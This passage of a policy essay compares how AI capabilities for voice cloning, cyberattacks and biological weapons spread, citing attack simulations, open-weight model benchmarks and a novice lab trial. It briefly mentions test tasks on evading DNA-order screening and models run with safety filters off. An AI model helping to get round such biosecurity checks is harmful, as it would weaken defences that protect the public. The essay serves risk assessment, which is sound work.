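In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time would finish only 3 per cent of attacks. If it could try every step twice, its success rate per step would rise to 99 per cent and it would finish 72 per cent of attacks, without any improvement in skill. Quick feedback therefore matters even more in hacking than in voice cloning, and defenders gain a lot if they notice failed attempts and block the second try.

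This may be partly why open models trailed closed ones by more on the long attack than on AISI's short exercises. Even the longer lag, nearly seven months, is short compared with voice cloning, where a free model may have taken as long as 31 months to match VALL-E. A forecaster who relied on the voice precedent would have expected hacking skills to spread more slowly than they did.

One reason for the difference is that hacking ability can spread without anyone deciding to publish a hacking model. Voice cloning needed specialised software, and the companies that built it knew what it was for. The market for programming help is huge, and a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find its weak points. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model for coding, reasoning and other tasks for software agents. One stage of its training ran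 for four weeks on about 10,500 processors. Anyone who downloads Beam gets the result, including whatever the model has learned about breaking software, without paying for that training.

Reflection rates Beam's effect on cyberattacks as "Limited", meaning that it doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add to the threat from comparable open models. This standard is fair for a single release but poor for judging a trend. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every release can be rated "Limited" while the models anyone can download keep getting better at cyberattacks.

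By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. So far, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed constant while the total doubled, so the number exploited also doubled, from perhaps 700 to roughly 1,400. If attackers had been too busy to use any more flaws, the share would have halved. The figures suggest that attackers' use of flaws has grown about as fast as the supply, but they don't show who used AI. They also don't show that the damage doubled, because attackers may use one flaw against a single victim and another against thousands.

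Cheap AI helps defenders more against hacking than against voice cloning. A software company that finds a flaw can fix it for every customer who installs the update, but no update can protect people from being fooled by a cloned voice on the phone. The voice precedent is therefore a better guide to how quickly hacking skills become available than to how much harm follows. Attacking a power grid is probably harder than most hacking, because the attacker also has to understand a particular operator's equipment, and public code may contain little about it.

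### Biological weapons

A novice who wanted to make a biological weapon would lack knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. AI can supply the knowledge directly and offer advice on the rest, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the work, and may wait days or weeks to find out whether a step has failed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how much AI helps novices with biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how to produce a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions turned off.

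Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and AI made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

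The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. These models probably gave these users a small benefit, or possibly none, and are unlikely to have given them a very large one.

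The novices often could not tell good advice from bad, a problem that voice cloning avoids because users can hear when a clone is bad. In one task the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

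Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their test was too easy for the novices in that it gave them an equipped laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. But novices would now find the task easier, because newer models are better and people are learning to use them.

The models have improved, at least on tests. Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on practical knowledge about human pathogens that could interest weapon makers. A score of 31 per cent beats the median expert answering questions in their own field. All 13 models scored higher, from 48 to 61 per cent, and Beam came first although its developers had built it mainly for coding and reasoning. Companies thus give away biological knowledge along with general ability, much as they do hacking skill.

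Models also do well on biology tasks that take place entirely on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three such tasks, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. The agents were weakest where a task called for new reasoning rather than published knowledge. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Compared with the laboratory trial, this result suggests that AI helps much more with the digital part of the work than with the physical part, although the two studies used different tasks and probably different models.

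The boundary between the two parts could move. The tasks that Liu and colleagues set included writing code for laboratory robots and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Toner recommends such checks as one of the defences. If more laboratories let customers run experiments remotely, an attacker could turn some of the physical work into instructions for a machine. That would remove part of the barrier that Hong's novices faced and make checks on customers and orders more important.

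Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability tests at OpenAI, thinks the warning signs are already strong enough. He wrote *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) in response to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4, the first model for which the company could not rule out significant help to ordinary people seeking biological weapons. Adler argues that other developers usually match a leading model within months, and that some will let anyone download the result. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's preview.

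The pathogen test suggests Adler was right that this kind of knowledge would soon be free to download. It is less clear whether the knowledge is enough. Hong's novices still mostly failed, although the models they used included some from the Claude Opus 4 series. Adler concedes that laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than people assume, and that few people want to harm others with biological weapons, but he thinks it unwise to rely on either.

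Cheap advice can matter even if materials stay expensive. Let A be what an attacker would have to spend on expertise and M the cost of everything else. If AI makes expertise free, the total cost falls by a factor of

(A + M) / M

For a cloned voice, M is close to zero, so the cost can fall almost without limit. If expertise were half the cost of a biological weapon, better models could at most halve the total. But someone with a laboratory and some training has already covered most of M, so the missing expertise may be nearly all of the remaining cost. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the related point that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can check the answers.

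The number of attempts also matters, because the expected number of successes is the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance of success. If free advice persuaded ten times as many people to try, expected successes would rise tenfold even if AI didn't improve each person's chances. A pathogen can also spread from person to person, so one success could do more harm than many cloned voices.

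Governments can control more of the inputs to biological misuse than to voice cloning. Materials and laboratories are among the kinds of scarce inputs that Sytsma wants governments to concentrate on. In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian argues that biological design tools are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and materials are easy to get across borders. Kyle Chan adds in the same collection that AI could help people find those materials, so scarcity offers protection only as long as suppliers check who is buying.

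### Where the voice precedent is too slow and where it is too fast

In the popular version of the precedent, about six years separate Tacotron 2 from Voice Engine. Likeness images and hacking both advanced much faster once a good general model existed. People began adapting Flux to real faces without any further invention, and uploads jumped in the month of its release. When laboratories improve general models, they now also develop most of the capability that would-be hackers need, and each new open-weight release makes it available to them. For capabilities like these, a forecaster should start from the months-long lag between closed and open models.

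Voice cloning overstates how fast a capability will spread when the scarce input is something other than a user's sample. For Bangla, the scarce input was recorded speech, which a small team with a studio could produce. Biological weapons require several scarce inputs, including a laboratory, which an AI model can't supply the way it can fill in a voice using recordings of other people. A single date for "AI biological weapons" would therefore be misleading. Expert-level answers to test questions are already widely available, but the ability to carry out the work has not visibly spread.

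The table below compares each of these four cases with the six conditions that made English voice cloning cheap and harmful. Like voice cloning, the cases weren't chosen at random, so the number of matches doesn't measure how often dangerous capabilities spread quickly.

| Condition | Languages with little recorded speech | Fake pictures of a real person | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
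| A general model can infer the missing input | The voice, yes; the language, no | Yes, from about 20 photos or fewer | Mostly, except details of the target | Knowledge only |
| Training data is abundant | No, but a few hundred hours will do | Yes | Yes, for public code | For published knowledge, less so for hands-on skill |
| Anyone can judge the output at once | Yes, if they speak the language | Yes | Usually | No, results are slow and novices miss errors |
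| No physical step follows | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most attacks | No |
| One good-enough output does the harm | Yes | Yes, even if viewers know it is fake | Sometimes, but many attacks need a chain of steps | Yes, and a contagious pathogen spreads by itself |
| Somebody publishes the general model | Yes, but often without the language | Yes | Yes, within months | Yes, for knowledge |
| Likely speed compared with English voice cloning | Slower by some years | As fast or faster | Faster for skills, uncertain for harm | Faster for advice, much slower for weapons |
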